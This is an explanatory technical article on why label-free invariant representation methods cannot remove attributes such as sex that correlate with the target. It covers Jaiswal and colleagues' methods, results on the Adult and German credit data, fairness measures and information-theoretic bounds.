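# Why Attributes Correlated with the Prediction Target Cannot Be Removed Without Labels

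## Nuisance factors, biasing attributes and the income data

Invariant representation learning trains machine learning models to make predictions without relying on certain information in their inputs. This information may be harmless, such as the lighting in a photograph of a face, or it may be a person's age, gender or race. Many methods need every training example to be labeled with the unwanted information. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that does not need these labels, but cautioned that it might fail where the aim is fairness between groups. In *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019), the same team went further, arguing that label-free methods cannot remove age, gender or race from a model of historical income data because these attributes correlate with income, so someone must label them.

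### Representations and invariance

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input x with a target y, the thing to predict. For a face-recognition model, x is a photograph and y is the identity of the person in it. For an income model, x is a census record and y is whether the person earns more than some amount. In a neural network, layers of arithmetic turn x into a list of numbers, the representation e, and the last part of the network computes its prediction from e alone. The income model in *Learning to Ignore* (Boedi and Grabner, 2021) had 128 numbers in its first hidden layer and 20 in its second, and those 20 were its representation.

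A representation e is invariant to a factor when e has the same distribution whatever value the factor takes. In the ideal case, two photographs of one person, one lit from the left and one from the right, produce the same e. No program given only e can then determine the direction of the light, and no prediction computed from e can depend on it. Invariance is useful even when fairness is not at issue, because a model that has learned to associate identity with lighting does badly on photographs taken in new lighting.

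A nuisance factor varies in the data but is independent of the target. Lighting is the standard example. Jaiswal and colleagues used the Extended Yale-B face data, which show 38 people under lighting from five directions. The training set has 190 photographs, one for each person under each lighting direction, so knowing the direction of the light doesn't help identify the person. This independence depends on how the photographs were taken. If the photographers had photographed half of the people only at dusk, lighting would have been a clue to identity and therefore not a nuisance factor.

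A biasing attribute, written z, correlates with the target but should not influence the prediction. Age and gender are the usual examples in income data. Men in the American census records described below are nearly three times as likely as women to have a high income, so a model trained only for accuracy can improve its accuracy by using gender or a proxy for it. Anyone with the data can measure this correlation, but deciding whether the attribute *should* influence the prediction requires a legal or moral judgement that the data do not contain. Years of schooling also correlate with income, yet few people would object to a model that used them.

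Jaiswal and colleagues use "unsupervised" in the title of their 2018 paper to mean training without labels for the unwanted factor, whereas in most of machine learning the word means training with no labels at all. Their method depends on target labels throughout training to tell relevant information from irrelevant. "Label-free" here likewise means without attribute labels.

### The Adult and German credit data

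Most experiments on this question use one of two old tables of personal records. The larger is Adult, also known as Census Income. According to its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive (*Adult*, 1996), Barry Becker extracted the records from the 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. The file has 48,842 rows, one per person, with columns including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) explains that 3,620 rows have missing values. Many papers drop these rows and use the remaining 45,222. Both Jaiswal papers mistakenly refer to predicting a person's "savings", but the column records annual income.

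About a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000. A copy of the original documentation, the *uci census codebook*, gives the share as 23.93% of all rows and 24.78% of the cleaned ones. The share differs widely by sex. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), which presents a classification method, uses the 32,561 rows of the training file, in which 1,179 of 10,771 women and 6,662 of 21,790 men are above the threshold. There is also a gap by race, which *FairTest* (2015), a study of a tool for detecting such disparities, measured on half of the data. Le Quy and colleagues note that a great many people under 25 or over 60 fall below the threshold, but give no rate.

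German credit is much smaller. It covers 1,000 people who took loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and its target records whether each of them kept to the contract. The 70% share of good credits does not estimate how often borrowers repaid, because the sample deliberately includes far too many bad credits, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) states. This later release corrects severe errors in the coding of the original, including one that undermines studies of gender. A single column combines sex with marital status, and single men share a code with women who are not single, so the column cannot be used to recover a borrower's sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) lists a series of papers that extracted a sex variable anyway, and calls such experiments "noisy at best". Le Quy and colleagues also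 extracted one to report more bad credits among women than among men. Their rates by age do not have this problem.

| Data | Group | Share with the positive outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | All 48,842 people | 23.9% | *uci census codebook* |
| | The 45,222 after cleaning | 24.8% | *uci census codebook* |
| | Women | 10.9% | *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* |
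| | Men | 30.6% | *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* |
| | Black people | 12% | *FairTest* |
| | White people | 25% | *FairTest* |
| German credit (good credit) | All 1,000 people | 70% | UCI Machine Learning Repository |
| | Aged 25 or under | 57.9% | Le Quy and colleagues |
| | Over 25 | 72.8% | Le Quy and colleagues |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome, and these tables are useful for the present question because base rates differ between groups. Adult still has serious faults as a benchmark. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced it to a supplement to the 1994 Current Population Survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version of 49,531 rows that keeps each person's actual income. Their main complaint is about the $50,000 income threshold. In 1994 the median American income was $26,000, and $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile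 of the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicts "below" for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

With the true incomes, they could move the threshold anywhere between $6,000 and $70,000 and repeat the experiments. Forcing a model to select men and women at equal rates reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult therefore probably understate how much accuracy is lost by imposing fairness on a more typical income question. Fabris and colleagues add that predicting income from demographic facts has little social use, and that people tend to under-report their earnings in household surveys.

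Ding and colleagues offered replacements for Adult, including an income table of 1,664,500 people from the 2018 American Community Survey, but researchers still use Adult. It was the most popular dataset in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, with 118 uses across 558 articles, and *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), a study of how to measure and explain unfairness, relies on it. The German data also remain in use. Six years after the correction, *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) describes them as a reliable benchmark and lists gender among their attributes.

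### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the gender column is not enough to stop a model from using gender. This policy is usually called fairness under unawareness (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*). In the Adult income data, the "relationship" column records a person's place in the household, and two of its possible values are "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column does not hide the sex of anyone with either value.

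Boedi and Grabner tested an income model with and without the gender column. It was 85% accurate both times. The difference between the rates at which it predicted a high income for men and for women was 0.16 with the column and 0.17 without it, so deleting the column did not narrow the gap.

A column that carries information about z in this way is a proxy. Most are less obvious than "Wife". Le Quy and colleagues mention postal codes, from which a model can infer race, and warn that deleting every column correlated with a protected attribute might leave data that is of little use for the task. Some cases are hard to classify. The CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, used Adult in a worked example about marketing a credit card and was willing to treat weekly working hours as a legitimate reason for selecting men and women at different rates. But it pointed out that hours may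 themselves reflect social pressure on women to stay at home and raise children. Work on representations responds to this difficulty by trying to keep the columns and remove from e whatever they jointly reveal about z.

### Measuring dependence and fairness

Whether such an attempt has worked depends on what one measures. Five measures recur in the literature.

Mutual information, I(a;b), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the Adult training file, uncertainty about income is 0.796 bits per person and falls to an average of 0.759 bits once sex is known, so I(y;z) is about 0.037 bits. This small value corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in base rates between the sexes. A small amount of mutual information left in a representation therefore does not guarantee that groups will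 receive similar treatment.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group: P(ŷ=1 | z=0) = P(ŷ=1 | z=1), where ŷ is the model's prediction. If a model predicts a high income for 20 of 100 women, it must do so for 20 of 100 men, whether or not the predictions are correct. A fully invariant representation e guarantees this, because e contains no information about z, and so neither does a prediction computed from e alone. Some authors use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) traces the common cut-off of 0.8 to a California employment commission in 1971; in the recorded incomes in Adult, the ratio of women's rate of high income to men's is 0.36.

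Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. A model that correctly identifies 60% of high-earning men must also identify 60% of high-earning women, and it must wrongly flag the same share of low earners of each sex. Equality of opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true-positive rates. A perfect predictor on Adult satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by about 20 percentage points. This is the simplest example of a wider conflict between fairness criteria when base rates differ.

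Calibration by group applies to models that output a probability. In every group, the share of people with a given score who have the positive outcome should equal that score. For example, if 100 women and 100 men each get a score of 0.3, about 30 women and 30 men should have high incomes.

The last measure applies to the representation, not the predictions. Researchers afterwards train a separate classifier, called a probe, to recover z from e. If it does no better than guessing, they conclude that the attribute is gone. The accuracy of guessing depends on the sizes of the groups. With five equally common lighting directions, it is 20%. In Adult, about 67% of the people are men, so a probe that has learned nothing can reach about 67% by answering "man" every time.

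Overall accuracy can therefore mislead. Boedi and Grabner fixed the hidden layers of their models and retrained the last layer to predict gender. On the model without the gender column, this probe recognized 86% of the men and 25% of the women, which is barely better than guessing when the two groups are weighted equally. On the model that received gender as an input, it still recognized only 46% of the women. Either the hidden layers had discarded much of the gender information or the probe was too weak to find it, and the probe's failure alone doesn't show which. The unchanged gap in predictions is better evidence that information about gender remained after the column was deleted.

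The fairness experiments in the 2019 paper by Jaiswal and colleagues depend on probes of this sort. The paper gives the attribute as age for Adult, with a baseline of 67% (the share of people in the larger group), and as gender for German credit, with a baseline of 80%. In the counts by Le Quy and colleagues, however, 67% is the share of men in Adult, and the German data splits roughly 80 to 20 by age. The paper may have swapped the two labels, although a different cut-off for age could also produce the Adult figure. If the labels were swapped, the German experiment concerned age and the coding error does not affect it. Otherwise, the experiment measured the removal of an attribute that the German table does not reliably record.

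## How label-free separation works and why it keeps the biasing attribute

The claim that removing biasing attributes requires labels began as a caveat about a method that worked very well without them. In 2018, Jaiswal and colleagues removed nuisance factors such as lighting more completely than rival methods trained with lighting labels. They warned that their method might fail on attributes that matter for fairness, and in 2019 they explained why. The networks in these papers are small, mostly one to three layers per component, and the group soon improved on the results, but the explanation does not depend on network size.

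### Earlier methods that use the labels

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) builds on the autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns x into e and a decoder network rebuilds x from e. The decoder also receives z, so e does not have to contain it. But e can still contain some information about z, particularly when z correlates with y, because e must also predict y. The paper therefore adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of e in the two groups. Given enough data, the penalty is zero only if the distributions are identical. A simpler method, NN+MMD, applies the penalty to an ordinary network.

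*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses a second network, the discriminator, instead of a penalty formula. The discriminator learns to predict z from e, while the encoder learns to make it fail. This is called adversarial training because the two networks have opposing objectives.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) considered the second network unnecessary and penalized an upper bound on I(e;z) directly. The penalty grows with the information e carries about x, but shrinks when e helps a decoder that already has z reconstruct x. Information about z doesn't help that decoder, so the encoder loses least by dropping it.

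All of these methods need the value of z for every training example. Someone must know in advance which factors to remove and then record them. For photographs, these factors could include lighting, pose, expression and background. Jaiswal and colleagues wanted to avoid that work.

### Splitting the representation in two

In Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance, the 2018 method, the encoder turns x into two lists of numbers, e1 and e2. The aim is for e1 to hold everything in x that is informative about y, and for e2 to hold the rest. A predictor computes y from e1 alone. A decoder rebuilds x from e2 and a deliberately damaged copy of e1. Two further networks, the disentanglers, check whether the two lists overlap. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

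L = α · L_pred(y, Pred(e1)) + β · L_dec(x, Dec(ψ(e1), e2)) + γ · L_dis(e1, e2)

L_pred is the error in predicting y. Training on L_pred alone would give an ordinary classifier, whose representation may contain any amount of information irrelevant to y.

L_dec is the error in rebuilding x. Minimizing it ensures that the two lists together fully describe the input, so at least one of them has to include lighting. The symbol ψ stands for the damage to e1. Jaiswal and colleagues used dropout, which sets a random selection of the numbers in e1 to zero on each pass.

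L_dis penalizes overlap between the lists e1 and e2. One disentangler learns to predict e2 from e1, and the other e1 from e2. If the lists were independent, neither could do better than guessing. The encoder is therefore trained to produce lists from which the disentanglers can recover only random numbers. The team updated the disentanglers five times for every update of the other networks, because a poorly trained disentangler gives the encoder misleading feedback.

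The noise is essential because, if the decoder received e1 undamaged, the encoder could put the whole photograph into e1, lighting included, and leave e2 empty. Predictions would be accurate, reconstruction would be perfect, and the lists would be independent, since an empty list shares no information with the other. All three terms would be low even though the network had separated nothing.

Dropout removes parts of e1 before it reaches the decoder but leaves e2 intact. Storing lighting in e2 therefore gives a better reconstruction than storing it in e1, and L_dis discourages storing it in both. Moving identity to e2 would also improve reconstruction, but it would ruin the predictions. Jaiswal and colleagues set α to 100, β to 0.1 and γ to 1 on every dataset, which weights prediction errors a thousand times as heavily as reconstruction errors.

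The ratio of α to β determines how much information leaves e1. The model is just a classifier if β is negligible, and just an autoencoder with an empty e1 if α is negligible. As β rises from zero, irrelevant factors move to e2 first, and beyond some point predictive factors follow. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend raising β for as long as accuracy on y improves, and neither the training nor the tuning uses z. They tried values from 0.000001 to 1 on faces and on rotated digits, and accuracy rose and then fell, as they expected.

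### Results on nuisance factors

The Extended Yale-B faces gave the clearest result. The trained network had to identify the same people in 1,096 other photographs. Jaiswal and colleagues then trained a probe to recover the lighting direction from e1. The figures below combine their two papers. The 2019 paper added the two partial versions of the method and the comparison with Moyer and colleagues.

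| Method | Lighting labels in training | Accuracy on identity | Lighting recovered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the lighting | – | – | 0.20 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | Yes | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial removal (Xie and colleagues) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Information penalty (Moyer and colleagues) | Yes | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | No | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Split representation, no disentanglers | No | 0.94 | 0.28 |
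| Full 2018 method | No | 0.95 | 0.24 |

A probe on e2 recovered the lighting 89% of the time, so the lighting information had moved to e2, as designed. Most of the improvement came from the competition between the predictor and the decoder, since the method reached 0.94 and 0.28 without the disentanglers.

The comparison with the older methods is less exact than the table suggests. The 0.57 for the variational fair autoencoder matches the 0.565 that Louizos and colleagues obtained with logistic regression, a linear classifier, whereas the 2019 paper describes its own probe as a two-layer neural network. When Louizos and colleagues used a random forest as the probe, they recovered the lighting from the same representation only 43.5% of the time. The label-free method still does much better than that.

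The label-free method also did well on computer-generated images of 1,393 chairs seen from many angles. It identified 74% of the chairs, and a probe recovered the viewing direction 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Adversarial removal, which had the direction as a label, identified 68% of the chairs, and a probe recovered the direction 69% of the time. On handwritten digits rotated to five angles, the label-free method's removal was far from complete, since a probe still recovered the angle 34% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

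Label-free separation can help with factors that nobody labeled. Jaiswal and colleagues took models trained on rotated digits, with no labels for stroke width, and tested them on digits with thinned or thickened strokes. On the thinned digits, the label-free method scored 88.0%, an ordinary network 87.2%, and adversarial removal 81.6%. Training a network to ignore the labeled factor had apparently made it more sensitive to stroke width.

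### Why the biasing attribute stays in e1

Lighting ends up in e2 because it doesn't help to identify anyone. Jaiswal and colleagues built their 2019 argument on this point. They treat an input as a set F of underlying factors. Some of these factors, the subset F_y, are informative about the target, and the rest are nuisance factors. The method sends F_y to e1 and the rest to e2. A biasing attribute correlates with the target, so the factors that express it, F_b, belong to F_y:

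F_b ⊆ F_y

The method therefore sends them to e1 along with schooling and occupation. In the paper's words, the loss "has no way to determine whether an essential factor is biased".

If the encoder has placed a person's sex in e1, moving it to e2 would make income harder to predict, so L_pred would rise. Reconstruction would improve slightly, because the decoder would receive the information intact, but β is small. L_dis would not change, because it penalizes only overlap between the two lists, and sex would still be in only one. The rise in L_pred therefore outweighs the gain in reconstruction, and sex stays in e1.

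Raising β does not solve the problem, because a β large enough to push predictive factors out of e1 would push out schooling as readily as sex. Suppose one analyst wants a model that ignores sex and another wants one that ignores schooling. Both have the same census records and incomes, and nothing in that data indicates which attribute to remove. The label-free method would therefore receive the same inputs and targets from each analyst and return the same kind of representation.

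The argument applies to more than this one design. Many label-free methods rely on the information bottleneck, which makes I(e;y) as large as possible while keeping I(e;x) small. Such a method discards lighting because encoding it increases I(e;x) without improving the prediction. Encoding a person's sex also increases I(e;x), but it improves the prediction of income, so the method keeps it. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore conclude that correlation with the target makes it "impossible" for label-free methods to remove biasing attributes automatically. They used the subset argument to extend the 2018 caveat to this general claim and ran no new experiment to test it.

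The argument is informal, and it has a gap. Jaiswal and colleagues describe F_y both as the factors that are informative about y and as the factors that contain all the information required to predict it, but these can differ. If women earned less than men only because they worked fewer hours, sex would correlate with income, but adding it to a model that already used hours would not improve the predictions. The encoder could therefore leave sex out of e1. Hours would still carry some information about sex, so e1 would not be free of z, but the subset argument does not cover that case. A proof has to specify what the representation keeps and how z relates to the other factors.

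### The discriminator that needs labels

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to bring in the missing information from outside. Unified Adversarial Invariance keeps the whole 2018 method and adds a discriminator, D_z, which learns to predict z from e1. If L_n stands for the three-term loss above, the new loss is

L = L_n + δ · L_z(e1)

L_z penalizes any information about z in e1, as a practical substitute for I(e1;z). Training alternates between teaching D_z with the true attribute labels and changing the encoder so that D_z's output matches labels drawn at random in the proportions of the training data. If 67% of the people are men, training pushes the encoder towards an e1 from which D_z can only produce "man" 67% of the time, whoever the person is. Information about z then moves to e2, where the decoder can still use it to rebuild x.

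Only training requires attribute labels. For a new person, the model computes e1 from x and predicts y from e1, without using z.

The new term conflicts directly with L_pred, because removing a predictive factor makes prediction harder. With lighting, e1 can hold everything about identity and nothing about lighting, so prediction and separation are both as good as they can be. Jaiswal and colleagues call this a "win-win equilibrium". They call the equilibrium with a biasing attribute "win-lose", and say that this holds for fair representation learning in general.

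Xie and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction two years earlier, between "win-win" and "competing" equilibria. With an ideal predictor and discriminator, their training objective reduces to minimizing

H(y|e) − δ · H(z|e)

where H(a|b) is the uncertainty that remains about a once b is known, and δ again stands for the weight on removal. If z is a nuisance factor, the encoder can bring H(y|e) to its minimum and H(z|e) to its maximum at once, and the value of δ makes no difference to the solution. If z helps to predict y, the encoder cannot reach both, and δ determines how much accuracy it gives up for how much removal. Their analysis assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

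The user can choose β by watching the accuracy on y, because removing lighting improves it. But this doesn't work for δ, because accuracy on y would normally be highest with δ at zero. Someone has to decide how much removal is enough, and measuring removal also requires attribute labels.

### The income and credit experiments

Jaiswal and colleagues tested the full method, including the discriminator, on Adult and German credit. They name the attribute as age for Adult and gender for German credit. The majority shares in their tables already made these labels doubtful, and other papers leave little doubt that the two are swapped. The data preparation goes back to a 2013 paper on fair representations by Richard Zemel and others. Slides on that work, hosted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), list gender for Adult and age for German credit. Louizos and colleagues reused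 the preparation and wrote the reverse in their text, but their plot of the Adult data colors the points as male and female. Xie and colleagues repeated the reversed labels. Moyer and colleagues noticed the discrepancy for Adult and corrected it in a footnote.

Counts in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) support the same conclusion. Only 69% of the people in German credit are men, whereas the majority group in the 2019 table makes up 80%. The Adult experiment therefore almost certainly concerned gender and the German one age, so the faulty coding of sex in the German data did not affect the result.

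The next table gives all the results from the 2019 paper. The first two rows are baselines for predicting y, which the paper's tables lack. One is the score for giving everyone the most common answer. The other is the score of an ordinary logistic regression in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), which prepared the data somewhat differently.

| Method | Adult: accuracy on income | Adult: probe for z | German: accuracy on credit | German: probe for z |
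|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, nothing removed | 0.84 | – | 0.74 | – |
| NN+MMD | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial removal (Xie and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Information penalty (Moyer and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Unified Adversarial Invariance | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

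On Adult, three of the four rival methods predict income no better, or hardly better, than a program that predicts a low income for everybody, and one of them, the information penalty, does six points worse. Such a program also reveals nothing about anyone's sex, so these methods' low probe scores are no achievement. Adversarial removal is the only rival that predicts income usefully, but a probe recovers sex from its representation 89% of the time. Only Unified Adversarial Invariance predicts income usefully while leaving the probe no more accurate than always guessing the more common sex.

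On German credit, the variational fair autoencoder and adversarial removal score exactly the share of the majority class. The best score, 0.78, is four points above the next best methods and above ordinary logistic regression. This is weak evidence because the dataset has only 1,000 people. In a test set of 200, four points would be eight people, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

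The rival methods' low scores on Adult seem to reflect their tuning as well as their capabilities. When Moyer and colleagues ran the variational fair autoencoder themselves, it predicted income with 84% accuracy, but a probe trained afterwards predicted z with 88% accuracy. In the same experiment, their own method scored 84% on income and 78% on z, compared with 69% and 68% in the 2019 table. Each method apparently had to trade accuracy on income against hiding z, as one would expect in a win-lose game.

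The scores for adversarial removal in the 2019 table agree, after rounding, with this rerun by Moyer and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had reported much better results, with 84.4% accuracy on income and a logistic regression unable to predict z. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the removal. The discriminator trained alongside the encoder predicted z poorly, as intended, but a new one trained afterwards predicted it easily.

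This makes the last row of the table surprising. Unified Adversarial Invariance relies on a discriminator of the same general kind, yet it matches the accuracy of a logistic regression with nothing removed, and the probe does not detect z. If the game is win-lose, we would expect the predictor to lose accuracy. The loss may be small on Adult, where the high income threshold means that parity between men and women reduces accuracy less than it would near the median. Or e1 may still contain information about z that a two-layer probe did not detect.

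The table also contains no label-free method, which matters more for the claim about labels. Jaiswal and colleagues ran their model without D_z on faces, chairs, digits and product reviews, but for Adult and German credit they report only the version with D_z and the labels. They also leave out the ordinary network that served as a baseline for the faces. They could easily have tested the claim directly by setting δ to zero, training on Adult, and probing e1 for sex. The 89% recovered after adversarial removal shows that the census columns contain ample information about z, but not how much of it a label-free split would leave in e1. For these datasets, only the subset argument supports the claim that label-free methods cannot remove the attribute.

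### Feature separation and forgetting

The group returned to the question twice within about a year. In late 2019, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, restated the claim in one sentence: label-free methods cannot remove biased information, since nothing tells them which of the predictive factors are biased. They gave no further argument and tested only nuisance factors, but their mathematics makes the original method easier to understand. Their objective, to be maximized, is

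J = α · I(e1;y) + I(x;{e1,e2}) − λ · I(e1;x) − γ · I(e1;e2)

The first two terms reward prediction and a complete description of x. The λ term penalizes all information stored in e1, and the γ term penalizes overlap. Jaiswal and colleagues showed that the 2018 loss is a relaxed form of this objective, in which dropout noise replaces the λ term. The noise makes information in e1 less useful to the decoder, which has the same effect as penalizing it. A factor stays in e1 only if it helps predict y enough to outweigh the penalty.

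An explicit penalty removed nuisance attributes almost perfectly. On rotated digits, a probe predicted the angle with 20% accuracy, the chance rate, compared with 34% for the 2018 method. On photographs of 264 people, accuracy on lighting and pose fell to chance, while accuracy on identity reached 87%.

The subset argument has a limit under this objective because it assumes that the model keeps every predictive factor. In the Adult training file, sex has an entropy of about 0.92 bits and provides 0.037 bits of information about income. If sex were the only factor in question and α were 1, as in the paper, the penalty for encoding it would exceed the predictive benefit once λ passed about 0.04, which is within the paper's search range of up to 0.1. A heavily compressed model could therefore drop sex without any labels, but only because sex is a weak predictor. It would also drop any legitimate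 predictor that was equally weak relative to its entropy. Proxies such as "Husband" and "Wife" would still remain in e1 if they were useful enough for predicting income.

The other method went in the opposite direction and used labels for everything. Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, first encode the whole input as a list of numbers, h, from which a decoder must be able to rebuild x. A separate network, the forget gate, reads x and produces a mask m with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the representation:

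e = h ⊙ m

An entry of m near 0 blocks the corresponding part of h, and an entry near 1 lets it through. The loss has four terms:

L = L_y(y, P(e)) + ρ · L_x(x, R(h)) + δ · L_z(z, D(e)) + λ · mᵀ(1 − m)

P predicts the target, R rebuilds the input, and D is a discriminator trained to recover z. The last term is smallest when every entry of the mask is 0 or 1, which encourages the gate to fully pass or fully block each entry. Feedback from D reaches only the forget gate, not the encoder, so the encoder continues to represent the full input while the gate learns what to mask.

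On the faces, forgetting matched the 95% accuracy of the 2018 method and lowered the lighting probe from 24% to the chance rate of 20%. On Adult it scored 0.85 with the probe at 0.67, and on German credit 0.76 with the probe at 0.80. Jaiswal and colleagues present these as the best results on both datasets, but they leave Unified Adversarial Invariance out of their fairness tables, though it had scored 0.78 on German credit the year before. They also leave out label-free methods, again arguing that an information bottleneck cannot remove factors that correlate with the target, so the model has to be forced to exclude them.

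*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that adversarial forgetting lost its perfect probe score on Adult when its output was put through standard scaling, a routine adjustment of the numbers to a common range. A classifier that could not predict z from the original output could do so after scaling.

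## What can be proved, and the conditions the proofs need

The subset argument is informal and has a gap, but two mathematical results support the claim more rigorously. The first gives a lower bound on the information about z in any representation that keeps everything the input holds about y. The second shows that a method with only inputs and targets cannot determine which predictive feature to discard. Both results depend on assumptions that real data can violate.

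### The least a sufficient representation can reveal

An encoder computes e from x, perhaps adding random noise. Suppose that e is sufficient, so it keeps all the information in x about y, and that z tells us nothing about y beyond what x does. The derivation starts from the probability of y given the other three variables:

- p(y|e,x,z) = p(y|x,z), because the encoder uses only x
- p(y|x,z) = p(y|x), because z adds nothing to x
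- p(y|x) = p(y|e), because e is sufficient

Together these steps give p(y|e,x,z) = p(y|e). Since x does not appear on the right, the equation survives averaging over x:

p(y|e,z) = p(y|e)

The variables y and z are therefore independent given e, so I(y;z|e) = 0. This is calibration by group, applied to a representation instead of a score. People with the same e have the same chance of a high income, whatever their sex.

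The chain rule for mutual information splits what e and y jointly reveal about z in two ways:

I(e;z) + I(y;z|e) = I(y;z) + I(e;z|y)

The second term on the left is zero, and mutual information is never negative, so

I(e;z) = I(y;z) + I(e;z|y) ≥ I(y;z)

The representation e contains at least as much information about z as the target y does. The excess, I(e;z|y), is the information e contains about z among people with the same outcome. If the excess is zero, any predictor that uses e satisfies equalized odds.

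This result applies when women earn less than men only because they work fewer hours, which is the case the subset argument did not cover. Even without the sex column, hours alone would carry at least I(y;z) bits of information about sex.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, proved that when the input x determines both the target y and the attribute z, the minimum information about z in a representation that keeps all information about y is exactly I(y;z), the mutual information between y and z. A representation that consists of y alone reaches this minimum. The minimum applies to every algorithm, including those trained with attribute labels. A method can go below it only by discarding some information about y, and attribute labels show which information to discard.

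### The minimum for sex on Adult

We can calculate I(y;z) for all 48,842 people in Adult from the counts of men and women in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*. If a share p of a group has a high income, the uncertainty about one member's income is −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits.

| Group | People | Income above $50,000 | Share | Uncertainty about income |
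|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48,842 | 11,687 | 23.9% | 0.794 bits |
| Men | 32,650 | 9,918 | 30.4% | 0.886 bits |
| Women | 16,192 | 1,769 | 10.9% | 0.498 bits |

Weighting the last two rows by the size of each group gives an average uncertainty of 0.757 bits once sex is known. This is 0.037 bits less than 0.794, the same difference as in the training file alone. Learning someone's sex outright gives 0.92 bits in this data, so the minimum of 0.037 bits is about 4% of that.

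A minimum this low shows only that removing all information about sex would also remove some predictive information. It might still be possible to remove almost everything the census columns reveal about sex beyond that minimum, so the result does not justify saying that the attribute must stay in the representation.

It also helps explain how Unified Adversarial Invariance could predict income as well as an ordinary model while a probe for z did no better than guessing. Consider a representation that contains only a person's true income category. It predicts income perfectly and reveals exactly 0.037 bits about sex. Men outnumber women both below the income threshold (22,732 to 14,423) and above it (9,918 to 1,769), so a probe's best guess is always "man", which is 67% accurate, the same as with no information. But a model using this representation would predict a high income for 30.4% of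 men and 10.9% of women. A probe accuracy of 67% therefore doesn't show whether a representation reveals the minimum of 0.037 bits about sex or nothing.

The real minimum on Adult is higher than 0.037 bits because the census columns do not determine income. If one person has a 10% chance of a high income and another has a 50% chance, a sufficient representation must distinguish them, even if both turn out to have low incomes. It must therefore reveal at least as much about sex as the probability P(y=1|x) does. When base rates differ and x leaves y uncertain, this probability reveals more about sex than the outcome does. How much more depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for Adult.

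### How far compression can go without labels

Some of the information above the minimum can be removed without any attribute labels. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, showed this for nuisance factors, which they define as variables n with I(y;n) = 0. They considered a weaker definition, which requires only that n add no information about y once x is known, but rejected it because every variable would then be a nuisance whenever x determines y. For example, if x determined a person's income, the person's sex would count as a nuisance even if it were correlated with income.

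Their theorem concerns a sufficient representation e that depends on n only through x. The proof takes four steps:

- I(e;x) ≥ I(e;y,n), because everything in e comes through x
- I(e;y,n) = I(e;n) + I(e;y|n), by the chain rule
- I(e;y|n) ≥ I(e;y), because y and n are independent
- I(e;y) = I(x;y), because e is sufficient

Combining them gives

I(e;n) ≤ I(e;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, which is the information e retains about the input beyond what the target requires. Reducing the surplus lowers the limit on every nuisance, without specifying any of them in the formula or the training. If x determines y, an ideal encoder can reduce the surplus to zero, which removes all nuisances completely. This is the theoretical basis for removing lighting from face representations by compression.

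Only the third step uses independence. If z correlates with y, knowing z already removes I(y;z) bits of uncertainty about y, so the step weakens to I(e;y|z) ≥ I(e;y) − I(y;z). Carrying this through and adding the minimum from above puts the biasing attribute between two limits:

I(y;z) ≤ I(e;z) ≤ I(y;z) + [I(e;x) − I(x;y)]

Compression therefore reduces the information e contains about z towards I(y;z), but cannot reduce it below that while e remains sufficient. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reaches a matching conclusion for factors that depend on one another. Once the target factor is known, a minimal representation of it contains no further information about the others. In the present notation, I(e;z|y) = 0, so the only information e contains about z is the minimum, I(y;z).

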